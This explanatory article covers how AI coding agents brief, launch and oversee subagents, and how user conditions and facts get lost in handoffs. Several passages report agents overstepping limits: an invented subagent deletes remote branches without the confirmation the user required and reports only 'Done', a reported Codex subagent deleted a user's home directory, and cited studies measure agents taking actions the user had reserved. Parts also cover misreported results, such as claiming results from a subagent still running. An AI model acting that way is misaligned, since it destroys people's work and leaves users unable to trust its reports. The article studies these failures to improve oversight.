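# How AI agents should supervise the subagents they launch

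## What happens when an AI agent launches a subagent?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. A subagent is an agent that another agent, its parent, launches to do part of the work. The parent sets the subtask and receives the result. Some sources call the parent the orchestrator, the lead or the main agent, and the subagent a child. Two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have subagents enabled by default.

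A parent agent and its subagent share very little text. Usually the subagent gets a description of its task, the parent gets a final message back, and neither sees much else of what the other has read or done. Most supervision problems start with this lack of shared information.

### The loop inside an agent

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it needs a harness to open files and run programs. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which some papers call the scaffold. At every step, the harness sends the model its instructions, the user's request and a record of the work so far. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as which file to read or which command to run. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the record and starts the next step. The loop stops when the model signals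 that it has finished or when the budget runs out.

For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found this loop as the main control structure in seven of them. One deliberately minimal agent, mini-swe-agent, has a single tool that runs shell commands, while another has 37 kinds of action. But wherever the model chooses its own next step, the tools cover reading, searching, editing and executing code.

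A model's context is all the text it can take into account at a given moment. It has a maximum length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and tool results fill it quickly. A test run may print thousands of lines when the agent needs only three. Rombaut found that mini-swe-agent crashes when it exceeds its limit, while most of the other agents cut or summarise older material. Problems can start well before the limit. OpenAI warns Codex users of "context pollution", where noisy intermediate output buries the useful information, and of "context rot", where performance declines as less relevant detail fills the conversation.

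Developers delegate mainly to keep the parent's context clean, since the clutter stays in the subagent's context. They also delegate to run independent tasks in parallel, and to give a particular kind of job its own instructions, its own tools or a cheaper model. Delegating uses more tokens because every subagent makes its own model and tool calls.

### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a parser, and the agent first needs to know which tests fail. It could run the test suite itself and take the whole log into its context, or it could delegate the run to a subagent. As of November 2026, Anthropic's documentation page *Create custom subagents* describes what happens when it delegates.

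The parent launches a subagent with an ordinary call to a tool named Agent, and the inputs include the type of subagent and its task. The parent picks the type that fits, using short descriptions already in its context. Claude Code comes with Explore, which searches code; Plan, which does research for a plan; and general-purpose, which can also make changes. Explore and Plan can't use the file-editing tools. Users can define more types by writing a text file with a name, a description, some settings and instructions.

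The parent also writes the brief, the message that sets the subagent's task. Here the parent might ask for only the names of the failing tests and their error messages. Even when the user picks the subagent by name, the user's message goes to the parent, which writes the brief from it. An ordinary subagent therefore sees the user's own wording only if the parent copies it into the brief.

Next the harness looks up the definition of the chosen type, selects a model and a set of tools, and builds a new context. Then a second loop starts, which works the same way as the one described above. The subagent runs the tests, perhaps finds that a package is missing, installs it, runs the tests again and reads the log. All of this accumulates in the subagent's context. If that context fills up, the harness compacts it without changing the parent's.

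When the subagent finishes, it writes a report as its last message. The harness places the report in the parent's context under a header that marks it as subagent output, and the parent continues working on the parser. If the subagent read 60,000 tokens of logs and wrote 200 words about them, the parent receives only the 200 words.

A subagent can also stop before it finishes its task. If it reaches a cap on its number of steps, Claude Code returns its output to the parent marked as partial. If a server error cuts it off, Claude Code now reports the error to the parent. Versions before 2.1.199 returned the error text as if it were the subagent's findings, according to the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

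A parent agent can resume most types of subagent after they finish. It receives an identifier for the subagent and can send a message to it, which restarts the subagent with its full history of tool calls and results. Explore and Plan subagents run once and return no identifier, so to ask a follow-up question the parent must launch a new subagent without the earlier history.

### What a new subagent receives

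The context that Claude Code builds for an ordinary subagent contains, in Anthropic's account:

- the subagent's own system prompt (the standing instructions that come before any conversation), with a few details such as the working directory;
- the brief;
- the project's instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, in which users keep rules and conventions;
- a snapshot of the state of the code repository, if there is one;
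- the full text of any "skills", reusable sets of instructions, that its definition lists;
- in some cases, the names of other agents in the session that it can send messages to.

When a Claude Code subagent starts, its context doesn't include the parent's conversation so far, the files the parent has read, the skills the parent has already used, the notes Claude Code keeps for the main conversation from one session to the next, or Claude Code's own system prompt. If the parent spent an hour working out with the user that a bug must be in one of two functions, the subagent starts without that conclusion unless the brief includes it.

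A rule in CLAUDE.md reaches most subagents automatically, but a rule typed into the chat reaches none of them. Explore and Plan are exceptions, since they start without the instruction files and the repository snapshot to keep research fast and cheap. Whoever writes a custom subagent can also leave out most instruction files. Anthropic reasons that most rules needn't reach the subagent because the parent still has them when it reads the result. For rules the subagent does need, such as an order to ignore a certain directory, Anthropic advises restating them in the request to delegate.

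These details also change between versions. In July 2026, Anthropic described the repository snapshot as dating from the start of the parent's session, so a subagent launched three hours in could start with a snapshot three hours old. By November, the harness took the snapshot when the subagent started.

### Forks

A fork is a subagent that starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation, including the hour of discussion about the two functions. It has the same system prompt, tools and model as the parent, plus a task of its own. Anthropic recommends forks when any other subagent would need too much background to be useful, or for trying several approaches from the same starting point.

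A fork starts with a copy of the parent's conversation, but what it does afterward isn't added to that conversation. The parent receives a final result, as it would from any other subagent. Forking therefore largely solves the subagent's lack of context, but it doesn't let the parent see any more of the subagent's work.

When a task needs the parent's context, a fork is cheaper than a fresh subagent, even though it starts with a long conversation. Model providers keep a processed version of text they have recently handled (a prompt cache), and a fork's first request can reuse it because the fork begins with the same text as its parent. A fresh subagent has a separate cache and would have to gather the background again. However, a fork also carries over the clutter of the old conversation, and a developer can't use a definition file to give it a narrower role or a smaller set of tools.

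In July 2026 Anthropic still described letting the model launch forks itself as experimental. By November this was on by default, though a fork can't launch another fork.

### Who decides to delegate

Five of the 13 agents in Rombaut's survey can launch subagents explicitly, each in a different way. The version of Codex he examined gives the model separate tools to spawn an agent, send it input, resume it, wait for it and close it. The model decides when to launch a subagent, what to assign it and when to collect its results. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, gives the model a single tool and a fixed set of roles (build, plan, explore and general). The model chooses the role, but the harness determines what each role may do. The plan role, for instance, can't edit most files.

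The other three are harder to place on that line. Cline, which runs inside a code editor, has two fairly simple delegation tools. Google's Gemini CLI runs the subagent in a separate loop with a turn limit and a deadline. When the deadline passes, it gives the subagent one last turn to produce some output for the parent. OpenHands records the delegation and the subagent's events in the same log as the parent's other actions. Rombaut takes this variety to mean that nobody has settled on the right design yet, which seems fair. His survey covers structure and not performance, so it doesn't show which of the five works best. It also leaves out Claude Code, whose source code Anthropic does not publish.

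The difference between a kit of tools and a menu of roles is now smaller. Codex also has built-in roles, a general one, a "worker" for making changes and an "explorer" for reading. Claude Code is built around roles, but its model can also message or stop a subagent. OpenAI now offers the kit to outside developers through its API, and lists six actions: spawn an agent, send it a message, give it a follow-up task, wait for news, interrupt an agent, and list all agents with their status. Every agent in such a run uses the same model and has access to the same tools, so the subagents differ mainly in what they have been told.

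An agent that has the tools to launch subagents may still need permission to use them. Rombaut describes Codex as giving the model full control over delegation, which is true of the code. But in mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex launched subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them. By September, OpenAI had also allowed requests for delegation in a project's instruction files. In ChatGPT Work, a related product that runs agents on OpenAI's servers, the model can delegate without a request at the highest setting, Ultra. Claude Code always allows this. Its model delegates whenever a task seems to match a subagent's description, whether or not the user has mentioned subagents.

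### Foreground, background and nesting

A parent agent can run a subagent in the foreground or the background. In a foreground run, the parent's conversation pauses until the subagent reports back. In a background run, the parent and the user keep working, and the report arrives later as a notification. A user can press Ctrl+B to move a foreground run to the background, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*.

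The main Claude Code agent now launches subagents in the background by default. In an ordinary interactive session, it can't choose to wait for a subagent unless the user changes a setting. A background subagent gets fewer built-in tools, so the same definition can produce a less capable subagent in the background than in the foreground, usually without an error message. The parent also has no result to report while a background subagent is working. Anthropic acknowledged in July that, before version 2.1.211, Claude sometimes reported results for a subagent that was still running.

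Subagents may launch their own subagents. For example, a reviewer might find six possible bugs and launch a subagent to check each one. Nesting depth is the number of levels of subagents below the main agent, and the limits on it changed considerably during 2026. The table draws on the pages already named and on *Nested sub-agents and authentication* from OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

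| Product | Levels below the main agent | Subagents running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, July 2026 | 5, fixed | no figure given |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 by default, adjustable | 20 by default, adjustable |
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 by default, adjustable | 6 open threads by default |
| Codex, September 2026 | no longer among the listed settings | adjustable, no default figure given |
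| OpenAI's programming interface, November 2026 | no fixed limit | 3 by default, adjustable |
| OpenClaw | 5 by default, adjustable from 1 to 5 | separate limit |

The number of subagents can grow exponentially with nesting depth. If every agent launches *b* subagents and nesting goes *d* levels deep, the total is *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*. With four subagents per agent, one level gives 4 subagents, three levels give 84, and five levels give 1,364. Real runs won't branch so evenly, but OpenAI advised Codex users to keep the default depth of one because of this kind of growth, warning that a broad instruction to delegate could turn into "repeated fan-out".

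A cap on how many subagents can run at once slows a run that launches many of them, but it doesn't reduce the total. Claude Code refuses new launches while 20 subagents are running, but sets no limit on the total over a session. OpenAI's interface has no limit on the total either.

The harness enforces the depth limit by preventing subagents at the lowest permitted level from launching others. An ordinary Claude Code subagent at that level doesn't receive the Agent tool, so it has to do the remaining work itself. A Claude Code fork still has the tool on its list, but calling it produces an error. Codex also disabled its delegation tools at maximum depth in the version Rombaut read. Above the lowest level, a subagent normally waits for the subagents it has launched and includes their findings in its own report. The main agent then receives one report from the reviewer, and it sees the six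 checkers' findings only as the reviewer describes them.

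## What can the parent not see, and what does the subagent not know?

A parent agent and its subagent exchange two texts, the brief and the report. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web research system in which nothing else passes between them.

The subagent is not told the user's own words, what the user has already refused, any unwritten limits, or often the reason for the task. The parent does not see the subagent's individual actions, its failed attempts, where it got its facts, or its doubts about them.

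### An invented example: deleting old branches

The following case is invented. A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. It can exist on the user's machine, on a server the whole team shares (the "remote"), or both.

A user asks a parent agent to delete old test branches, leave the release branches alone, and get confirmation before deleting anything on the remote. The parent gives a subagent this brief: "Delete all test branches with no commits in the past 90 days. Do not touch release branches." The subagent finds 14 such branches, nine of which also exist on the remote, deletes them in both places, and reports only "Done". One of the nine held a colleague's unfinished work.

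The brief left out the condition about confirmation and changed "old" to "90 days". The subagent can't tell that the parent, not the user, chose that number.

| Step | Who could notice the error | Information needed | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent writes the brief | Parent | The user's request, to compare with the brief | Yes |
| The subagent finds nine of the branches on the remote | Subagent | The condition about confirmation | No |
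| The subagent runs the deletion | Parent | The command | No |
| The subagent runs the deletion | User | A permission prompt that shows the command | Only if the harness asks |
| The report arrives | Parent | A list of what the subagent deleted, and where | No, unless the parent inspects the remote |
| The parent tells the user that the job is finished | User | The same list | No |

The parent could have caught the error from its own context only while it was writing the brief. After that, the parent still knew the condition but did not know what the subagent was deleting, and the subagent did not know the condition. Nobody asked the user for confirmation, so the user will reasonably conclude that nothing on the remote has changed, and the colleague may well be the first to find out that it has.

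If the brief had dropped the condition about release branches instead, the subagent would have had a better chance. It could see names like "release/4.2" in its own list, and programmers generally know that such branches matter. But nothing in the repository indicates that this user wants to be asked first.

A subagent often can't ask the user directly. According to Anthropic, subagents in Claude Code can't use the tool for asking the user questions, even if their definition lists it. A permission prompt can still reach the user, but the harness raises it because of a rule about the command, whether or not the subagent is unsure. Some subagents can message the main agent, but that only helps if the subagent suspects that something is missing, and this brief looked complete.

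### What gets lost on the way down

A subagent that lacks a detail may guess. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes a booking agent a summary that is accurate but omits the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

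Subagents also waste work when they don't know the purpose of a task. Lan and colleagues report that subagents given only the instruction tend to search aimlessly or re-investigate facts the parent has already confirmed.

In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep a user's limits. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user wants something prepared but reserves certain actions. For example, the user might want a referral letter drafted but not faxed. The agents had the tools to do both, and nobody tried to mislead them. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% for hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work and pass it down.

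With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, the user's condition was weak or absent by the time it reached the acting agent in 44.7% of tasks. In 92% of those cases, the lead agent weakened or dropped it at the first handoff, when restating the task. Sol subagents still took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks in the hierarchies. That rate rose to 24.9% when Sol led subagents running the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano. It averaged about 9% when the lead was also Nano, which seldom dropped the condition. The two leads surely differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that losing the condition made Nano subagents more likely to take reserved actions.

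Lost conditions can't explain every overstep, though. In the deepest hierarchies, Qwen3.7 Plus took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the judge model found a weakened or missing condition in only 1.3%. The judge missed about one loss in six when Xu and colleagues compared it with human labels, far too few to explain the difference. In most of the tasks where an agent took a reserved action, it had apparently received the limit and overstepped it anyway.

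Xu and colleagues also cite an incident from July 2026, when a Codex subagent deleted most of a user's home directory while cleaning up one project. This is a weak example of a lost condition, because a fuller brief might not have prevented it. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux attributed such deletions mostly to an "honest mistake" the model made when it had full access and no sandbox. It tried to redefine the variable that points to the home directory, then deleted the real directory.

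A brief can also mention a condition without making clear that it is binding. In the branch example, the brief might have included "the user likes to stay informed about remote deletions". Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of weakening in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. One agent correctly identified a blocker, such as a missing security approval, a second wrote the handoff, and a third acted on it. The third agent never took the forbidden action when the handoff stated the blocker directly, but took it in 60.8% of runs when the handoff left the problem for someone else to resolve.

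We can't infer much about ordinary use from those rates, because the researchers steered the handoffs towards particular distortions and had the acting agent not treat mere caveats as reasons to stop. Their repair test is more informative. When they restored the full description of the blocker to 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a separate test, they left the same handoffs unchanged and told the acting agent to check for authorisation, and the rate fell to 1.6%. A parent therefore can't conclude from an acceptable result that its brief was sound.

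The parent may even lose the condition before it writes the brief. In a long session the harness replaces older conversation with a summary, which may omit something the user said at the start. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, point out that such errors are silent, that later work builds on them, and that nobody can undo them once the original history is gone. The parent can then no longer check its brief against the user's request.

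### What gets lost on the way up

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) followed individual facts through a simulated bank's checks on its customers. In one scenario, a customer's name matches that of a politician on a watch list. A subagent finds that the date of birth and nationality differ, which clears the customer. If its report omits this, the parent escalates the case unnecessarily. In another scenario, the missing fact is that a company has a hidden owner, and the parent fails to escalate when it should.

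In scenarios where a fact had to pass through two handoffs, subagents running Qwen2.5-32B found 26 such facts, and 22 were lost along the way. With gpt-4.1-mini, one of 18 was lost. A single agent lost none because it had no handoffs. In these cases, the parent makes the wrong decision because the report is faulty, so an investigator who examines only the parent will miss the cause.

The numbers are small, both models are now old, and only 8 of 596 runs handled the whole case correctly. Li and Wang also checked for set markers in the handoff text, so a paraphrase could count as a loss. The large difference between the models suggests that better models write better reports. With Qwen, the setup with subagents uncovered relevant facts in more runs than the single agent did (27 of 100, against 16), but it then lost most of what it had found.

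Facts also come with doubts and restrictions. *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a benchmark of handoffs, sorts these into hedges, limits on who may receive a fact, bans on disclosing it, and statements that it came from a private source. A missing hedge is probably the hardest for a parent to notice. If a subagent thinks a network fault probably caused a test to fail, but leaves out the "probably" in its report, the parent has no reason to look further.

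A subagent leaves some things out of its report because it doesn't recognise their importance. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text-based worlds, each with hidden rules that fit into 300 characters. One agent played a world eight times and kept its whole history. In a separate chain, eight agents played once each, and each inherited only a 300-character note from the agent before. For all six models, the chain finished at about the level the single agent had reached after four games.

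A chain of agents that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent, so swapping agents did no harm in itself. The notes lost information because a rule that takes several games to notice looks like noise in any one game, so the writer leaves it out. Liu's agents worked one after another, and real reports are usually longer than 300 characters, which helps. But the same loss could happen to a parent with several subagents. Three of them might each run into an odd error, dismiss it and report success, even though the three errors together would have pointed to the cause.

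### How the loss grows with depth

If each handoff keeps a given condition with probability *p*, the condition survives *k* handoffs with probability *p*^*k*. For *p* = 0.95 and five handoffs that is about 0.77, so the condition is lost almost a quarter of the time. If the user set three conditions, all three survive five handoffs with probability 0.95^15, or about 0.46. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to the share of a user's intent that gets lost. With a loss of 3% per handoff, 14.1% is gone after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. These rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the formula.

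The calculation assumes that the condition has the same chance of surviving each handoff, whatever happened at the others. It also assumes that a lost condition never comes back, although a subagent might rediscover one in an instruction file.

The results from Xu and colleagues don't fit this pattern. If losses were equally likely at each of three handoffs, with *p* = 0.95, about 35% of them would come at the first. In their three-level hierarchies, 71.9% did. Deeper hierarchies also didn't lose conditions more often overall. Conditions seem most likely to be lost when an agent first turns the user's request into a task for another agent. Perhaps a condition that survives this step has become an explicit rule, which later agents can copy more easily. If so, the formula underestimates losses at the first handoff and overestimates them at later ones.

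Harm was more common in deeper hierarchies, with reserved actions rising from 2.7% of tasks with one level to 19.8% with three. Xu and colleagues think that deeper hierarchies give existing losses more chances to turn into actions. They don't blame depth alone, because the deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls. The number of agents is a less likely cause, since networks of up to eight agents without a supervisor stayed below 1%.

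When reports pass up through several levels of subagents, they become summaries of summaries. Liu tried a version of the chain in which each writer could read the records of all earlier games, with the note still limited to 300 characters. On the worlds with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of what the ordinary chain had lost, so most of the damage came from repeated summarising and less from the short format. A middle-level subagent that writes its report from its own subagents' reports has the same problem as a writer in the ordinary chain, because it works from summaries instead of the original records.

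### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists study delegation using principal-agent theory, in which a principal (such as an employer, patient or client) relies on an agent who knows or does things the principal can't observe. In the 1980s Kenneth Arrow distinguished two versions of this problem. Hidden information is something the agent knows and the principal doesn't, as when a mechanic knows whether a customer's brakes need replacing. Hidden action is what the agent does out of the principal's sight, such as how hard a travelling salesman works.

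*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the ideas of hidden information and hidden action to systems of AI agents. It uses "hidden information" narrowly, to mean what an agent knows about its own type before it gets the job. The broader sense is more useful for subagents, because many run on the same model as the parent, and the information that matters is what they learn while working. In the branch example, the nine branches on the remote were hidden information, and deleting them was a hidden action.

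*Governing AI Agents* (2025), which draws on the economist Joseph Stiglitz, applies the theory to people who use AI agents. It notes that a rule requiring agents to disclose everything relevant is harder to apply to AI agents than to human ones, because researchers can't yet say reliably what an AI system "knows". Instructing a subagent to report all its doubts has the same problem.

Principal-agent theory describes fairly well what the parent cannot see, but it is poor at describing what the subagent does not know, because its standard models assume that the agent understands what the principal wants and may prefer something else. The subagent in the branch example had no competing interest, and would presumably have waited for confirmation if the brief had mentioned the need for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* accounts for such missing instructions by counting a "specification"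 gap at every handoff, separate from the gaps in information and action.

The usual remedies don't carry over easily either. Employers can tie pay to results, but a subagent earns no wage and has no career to protect. Training may still give it habits that work against the user, such as being too eager to finish, and the parent can't use pay to correct them.

Unlike an employer, though, a parent can give the same brief to two copies of a subagent and compare their reports. This catches random slips better than shared blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two copies of one model would probably agree even more often. Both copies would also lack the condition about the remote, because their shared brief omits it.

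The harness can also record everything a subagent does. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file, which it deletes after 30 days by default. An employer usually can't watch everything an employee does, but a subagent's actions are hidden from the parent only because nobody has put the transcript into the parent's context.

### Why the parent doesn't read everything

If the parent read the whole transcript, it would lose the main benefit of delegating, which is saving its own context. Lan and colleagues give the parent room for 128,000 tokens and each subagent room for 64,000. Two 64,000-token transcripts would fill the parent's context, leaving no room for the user's question. The parent would do better to run the searches itself, since that would use the same amount of context without having to run the subagents as well.

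The gap in what the subagent knows takes fewer tokens to narrow than the gap in what the parent can see. A sentence about remote deletions would have added perhaps 15 tokens to the brief. But unless the parent uses a fork, it is hard to know in advance which sentence the subagent will need.

The parent can learn more about what the subagent did by checking selected results instead of reading everything. After the report "Done", it could list the branches on the remote, using a few hundred tokens, and see that nine had disappeared. The harness, a second agent or the user can read the transcript without adding anything to the parent's context. But the parent can't tell from a one-word report where to look, or whether it should look at all. It would have to decide before launching the subagent that it will check for remote deletions itself.

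## What should the parent tell the subagent?

A parent should usually tell its subagent the task, the reason for it, the relevant facts, and any limits in the user's own words. Copying the whole conversation uses more tokens and doesn't reliably give better results. A one-line brief is quick to write, but the subagent may use thousands of tokens finding out what the parent could have told it.

### Five ways to share context

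| Method | Cost in tokens | What it preserves | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short brief | Very few at first, often many later | The task as the parent worded it | Almost nothing |
| Structured brief | Perhaps a few hundred | Whatever the parent selects under each heading | Only that selection |
| Fork | The whole conversation at every step, mostly at a discount | The user's exact words and the parent's reasoning | Any private data, clutter and mistakes in the conversation |
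| Shared files or memory | A short pointer, plus whatever the subagent reads | Exact wording and long records | Everything in the store, to every agent that can open it |
| Messages during the work | Some for each exchange, in both contexts | Details that nobody knew were missing at the start | Whatever the agents send |

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes problems caused by short briefs. The lead agent gave instructions like "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

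Missing background can also make agents use more tokens. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on user instructions with parts removed or made ambiguous. When the background was missing or ambiguous, agents used 66,600 more tokens on average than with full instructions, and they succeeded no more often.

A structured brief has set headings, such as goal, background and limits. The delegation rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use subagents, require every brief to be self-contained. They also call for the parent to resume an existing subagent that already has the relevant context, which saves explaining it again.

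A fork needs no brief because it inherits the parent's conversation, but every model call it makes includes that conversation. If the conversation is 80,000 tokens long and the fork makes 20 calls, the inherited text adds 1.6 million input tokens, although the provider charges less for text in its prompt cache. A 500-token brief would add 10,000 tokens over the same number of calls. *ContextPipe* (2026) notes that a fresh subagent gets no cache discount on its first call unless the harness arranges for it to share its opening text with the parent.

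A fork inherits the parent's conversation, but may not need much of it. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions and kept, for each subtask, only the earlier steps it depended on. This cut input tokens by 8% in the shortest sessions and 33% in the longest. A fork also inherits the parent's assumptions, which makes it a poor reviewer of the parent's work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that when Claude can start forks on its own, it may ask a fork to check work produced in the same conversation the fork was copied from.

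With shared files, the parent can pass on a long record without filling the subagent's context. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), the parent copies its original instructions word for word into the subagent's task but puts the history of earlier work inside a wrapper. If the subagent prints the wrapper, it sees only the last part of the history, but its code can still open the rest.

When several subagents read the same document, each one has to process it separately. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) identifies this repeated reading as the main recurring overhead in its system, in which a parent writes a script that launches many subagents at once. Caching helps, but *Spine* (2026) explains that an ordinary cache can't reuse shared text that follows different openings. A harness should therefore put the shared documents first and each subagent's task after them.

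*EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models, lets developers either give a subagent its parent's memory or start it with an empty one. Sharing memory saves repetition, but if one agent records a mistaken conclusion, the others may treat it as established.

### Messages during the work

The parent can't predict everything a subagent will need. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets subagents pause and message the parent whenever they meet an obstacle they can't overcome themselves. Each message contains the subagent's status, its request, and the tool output that supports the request. The parent can then change the subtask, add background, swap tools, extend the budget or stop the subagent. If the subagent continues, it keeps its history.

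In one experiment, subagents lost access to a tool while using it. Those that could message the parent recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. In the alternative setup, the parent checked in every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent checks improved recovery but used more resources, and on full tasks they could interrupt the work enough to lower overall success.

On GAIA2, a benchmark where circumstances change during the task, the system solved 55.5% of tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash subagents, compared with 44.5% for a single agent on the same model. It also cost 36% less per task because the subagents had smaller contexts and toolsets. Still, a missing tool is much easier to notice than a condition missing from the brief.

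Agents can also send too much. Anthropic found that its early research agents distracted each other with excessive updates. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) proposes that a message should contain only the information later agents need to act, and leave out the sender's reasoning. With this rule, the coding system SWE-agent used 47% fewer tokens per solved task.

### AOrchestra: instruction, context, tools and model

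Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe every subagent by four things:

- the instruction, which sets the objective and how to recognise success;
- the context, which is the background the parent selects for this subtask;
- the tools the subagent may use;
- the model that runs it.

The parent fills in all four each time it delegates, so it doesn't depend on a fixed set of roles. Its only actions are to delegate and to finish, so it can't search or edit anything itself. It gets up to ten attempts at a task.

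One of their cases shows how the context field develops. The question was how many figures in a museum's set of Chinese zodiac animals have a visible hand. In the first brief, the parent included catalogue numbers recalled from memory, and the subagent found that they belonged to unrelated drawings. In the second brief, the parent told the next subagent not to use those numbers. The fifth subagent noticed that the snake's hands are hidden in its sleeves before it ran out of time, and the parent included that finding in the sixth brief. After ten attempts and about three dollars, the parent gave the correct answer, 11.

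With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, AOrchestra solved 80.0% of GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and other tools. The best competing system solved 66.1%. AOrchestra also led by 52.9% to 34.3% on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and by 82% to 64% on real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). The GAIA runs cost $0.79 per question, about eleven times as much as a simple single agent on the same model.

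AOrchestra's advantage over single agents was much smaller when Feng and colleagues reran the comparison. In the original paper, AOrchestra beat a simple single agent on GAIA by 80.0% to 49.1%. In the rerun, it won by 76.4% to 69.1% on GAIA and lost by 39.8% to 46.9% on GAIA2. Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but that gave them no reason to inflate the single agent's score. Much of the original lead probably came from weak baselines.

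### No context, full context or selected context

Ruan and colleagues also varied the context field alone, on 50 GAIA questions. Subagents received only the instruction, everything in the parent's context, or the parent's selection from it. The paper reports average scores of 86%, 84% and 96%, respectively. But its scores for the three difficulty levels imply overall scores of 84%, 84% and 92%. That makes four more correct answers out of 50 with the parent's selection, which is weak evidence that selecting context helps. The subagents' prompt also included the user's original question in every condition, so even those given only the instruction were better informed than many real subagents.

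A much larger experiment suggests that the right amount of context depends on which model is stronger. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had one model start fixing a software bug and another finish it. The second model received either the edited files alone, the files with a summary, or the files with the full transcript. The table shows how much of the quality gap between the weaker and stronger models was recovered in each case. The first model wrote the summaries used in the table.

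| Models | Full transcript | Summary | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, strong to weak | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT, strong to weak | 79% | 72% | 53% |
| Claude, weak to strong | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| GPT, weak to strong | 36% | 40% | 84% |

The weaker model needed the stronger one's reasoning, but the stronger model did worse when given the weaker one's transcript. For the Claude pair, starting over with the strong model cost $0.90 per task and solved more tasks than passing it the weak model's full transcript, which cost $1.61 per task.

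These models were taking turns on one task, whereas a subagent gets a smaller task of its own. But parents often delegate to cheaper models, and when the work passed to a cheaper model, a summary did about as well as the full transcript. A parent should therefore explain more when it delegates to a weaker model. If the subagent is the stronger model, the parent's half-formed theories may do more harm than good.

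### SearchSwarm: teaching a model to brief

Lan and colleagues wrote SearchSwarm's rules to prevent the aimless and repeated searching that follows thin briefs, a problem they observed but did not measure. Their harness tells the parent to treat each subagent as a collaborator who has just joined the project. The brief must cover:

- what to investigate, what evidence would help and what result to return;
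- why the subtask matters to the larger question;
- what the parent has established and what is still uncertain;
- which leads it has tried or ruled out, and where the evidence is weak or contradictory.

The parent must also keep guesses separate from confirmed facts. The delegation tool has a second field for the subtask's goal, but the harness uses it only to label the returned report. If the parent explains the purpose only there, the subagent never sees it.

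The rules seem to help. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% without subagents, 50.0% with a delegation tool but no guidance, and 57.7% with the full set of rules. Those rules also encouraged the model to delegate more and required subagents to cite sources, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better briefs.

The smaller Tongyi DeepResearch model never called the delegation tool when given only rules, so Lan and colleagues trained it on examples. They ran the harness on research questions, kept the sessions that ended in a correct answer, and removed those with faults such as invented citations. They then fine-tuned the model to reproduce the reasoning and tool calls in the remaining sessions. In some sessions they paired a strong parent with weaker subagents, because a parent that gets unreliable reports has to divide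 the work more carefully and check more of the results.

The trained model, SearchSwarm, scored 68.1% on BrowseComp, up from 43.4% before training. It also scored 73.3% on the Chinese version, 82.5% on GAIA and 80.8% on the search benchmark xbench-DeepSearch. Perhaps a third of the gain came from better research in general rather than from delegation, since with subagents switched off the trained model still scored 52.0% on the 200-question subset, against 43.5% for the original. The training also selected for correct answers, which a session can reach despite a poor brief.

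### When each agent holds part of the answer

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes a "hidden profile" experiment, a design psychologists use to study human groups. Four agents discuss a decision, such as whom to hire, then vote between two options. The facts all four know favour the wrong option, but facts that only one agent knows should settle the decision in favour of the right one.

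Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85% of episodes, while groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups fail in a similar way. People either don't mention what only they know, or drop it once the others agree.

We can't infer from the low scores in this experiment how often a parent would choose wrongly, because the agents were peers with nobody in charge. A parent makes the decision itself, and its subagents usually don't see each other's conclusions, so they have no consensus to give in to. Anthropic thinks agents already work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, which is roughly how a parent uses a subagent.

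But the single agent's near-perfect score suggests that the models could reason well enough from the facts, and the groups failed because they didn't share or weigh those facts properly. A subagent can also hold a decisive fact without realising that it matters. It is more likely to notice if the brief explains what decision the parent has to make, though the experiment didn't test this. If the parent wants independent findings, it should also not tell each subagent what the others have concluded.

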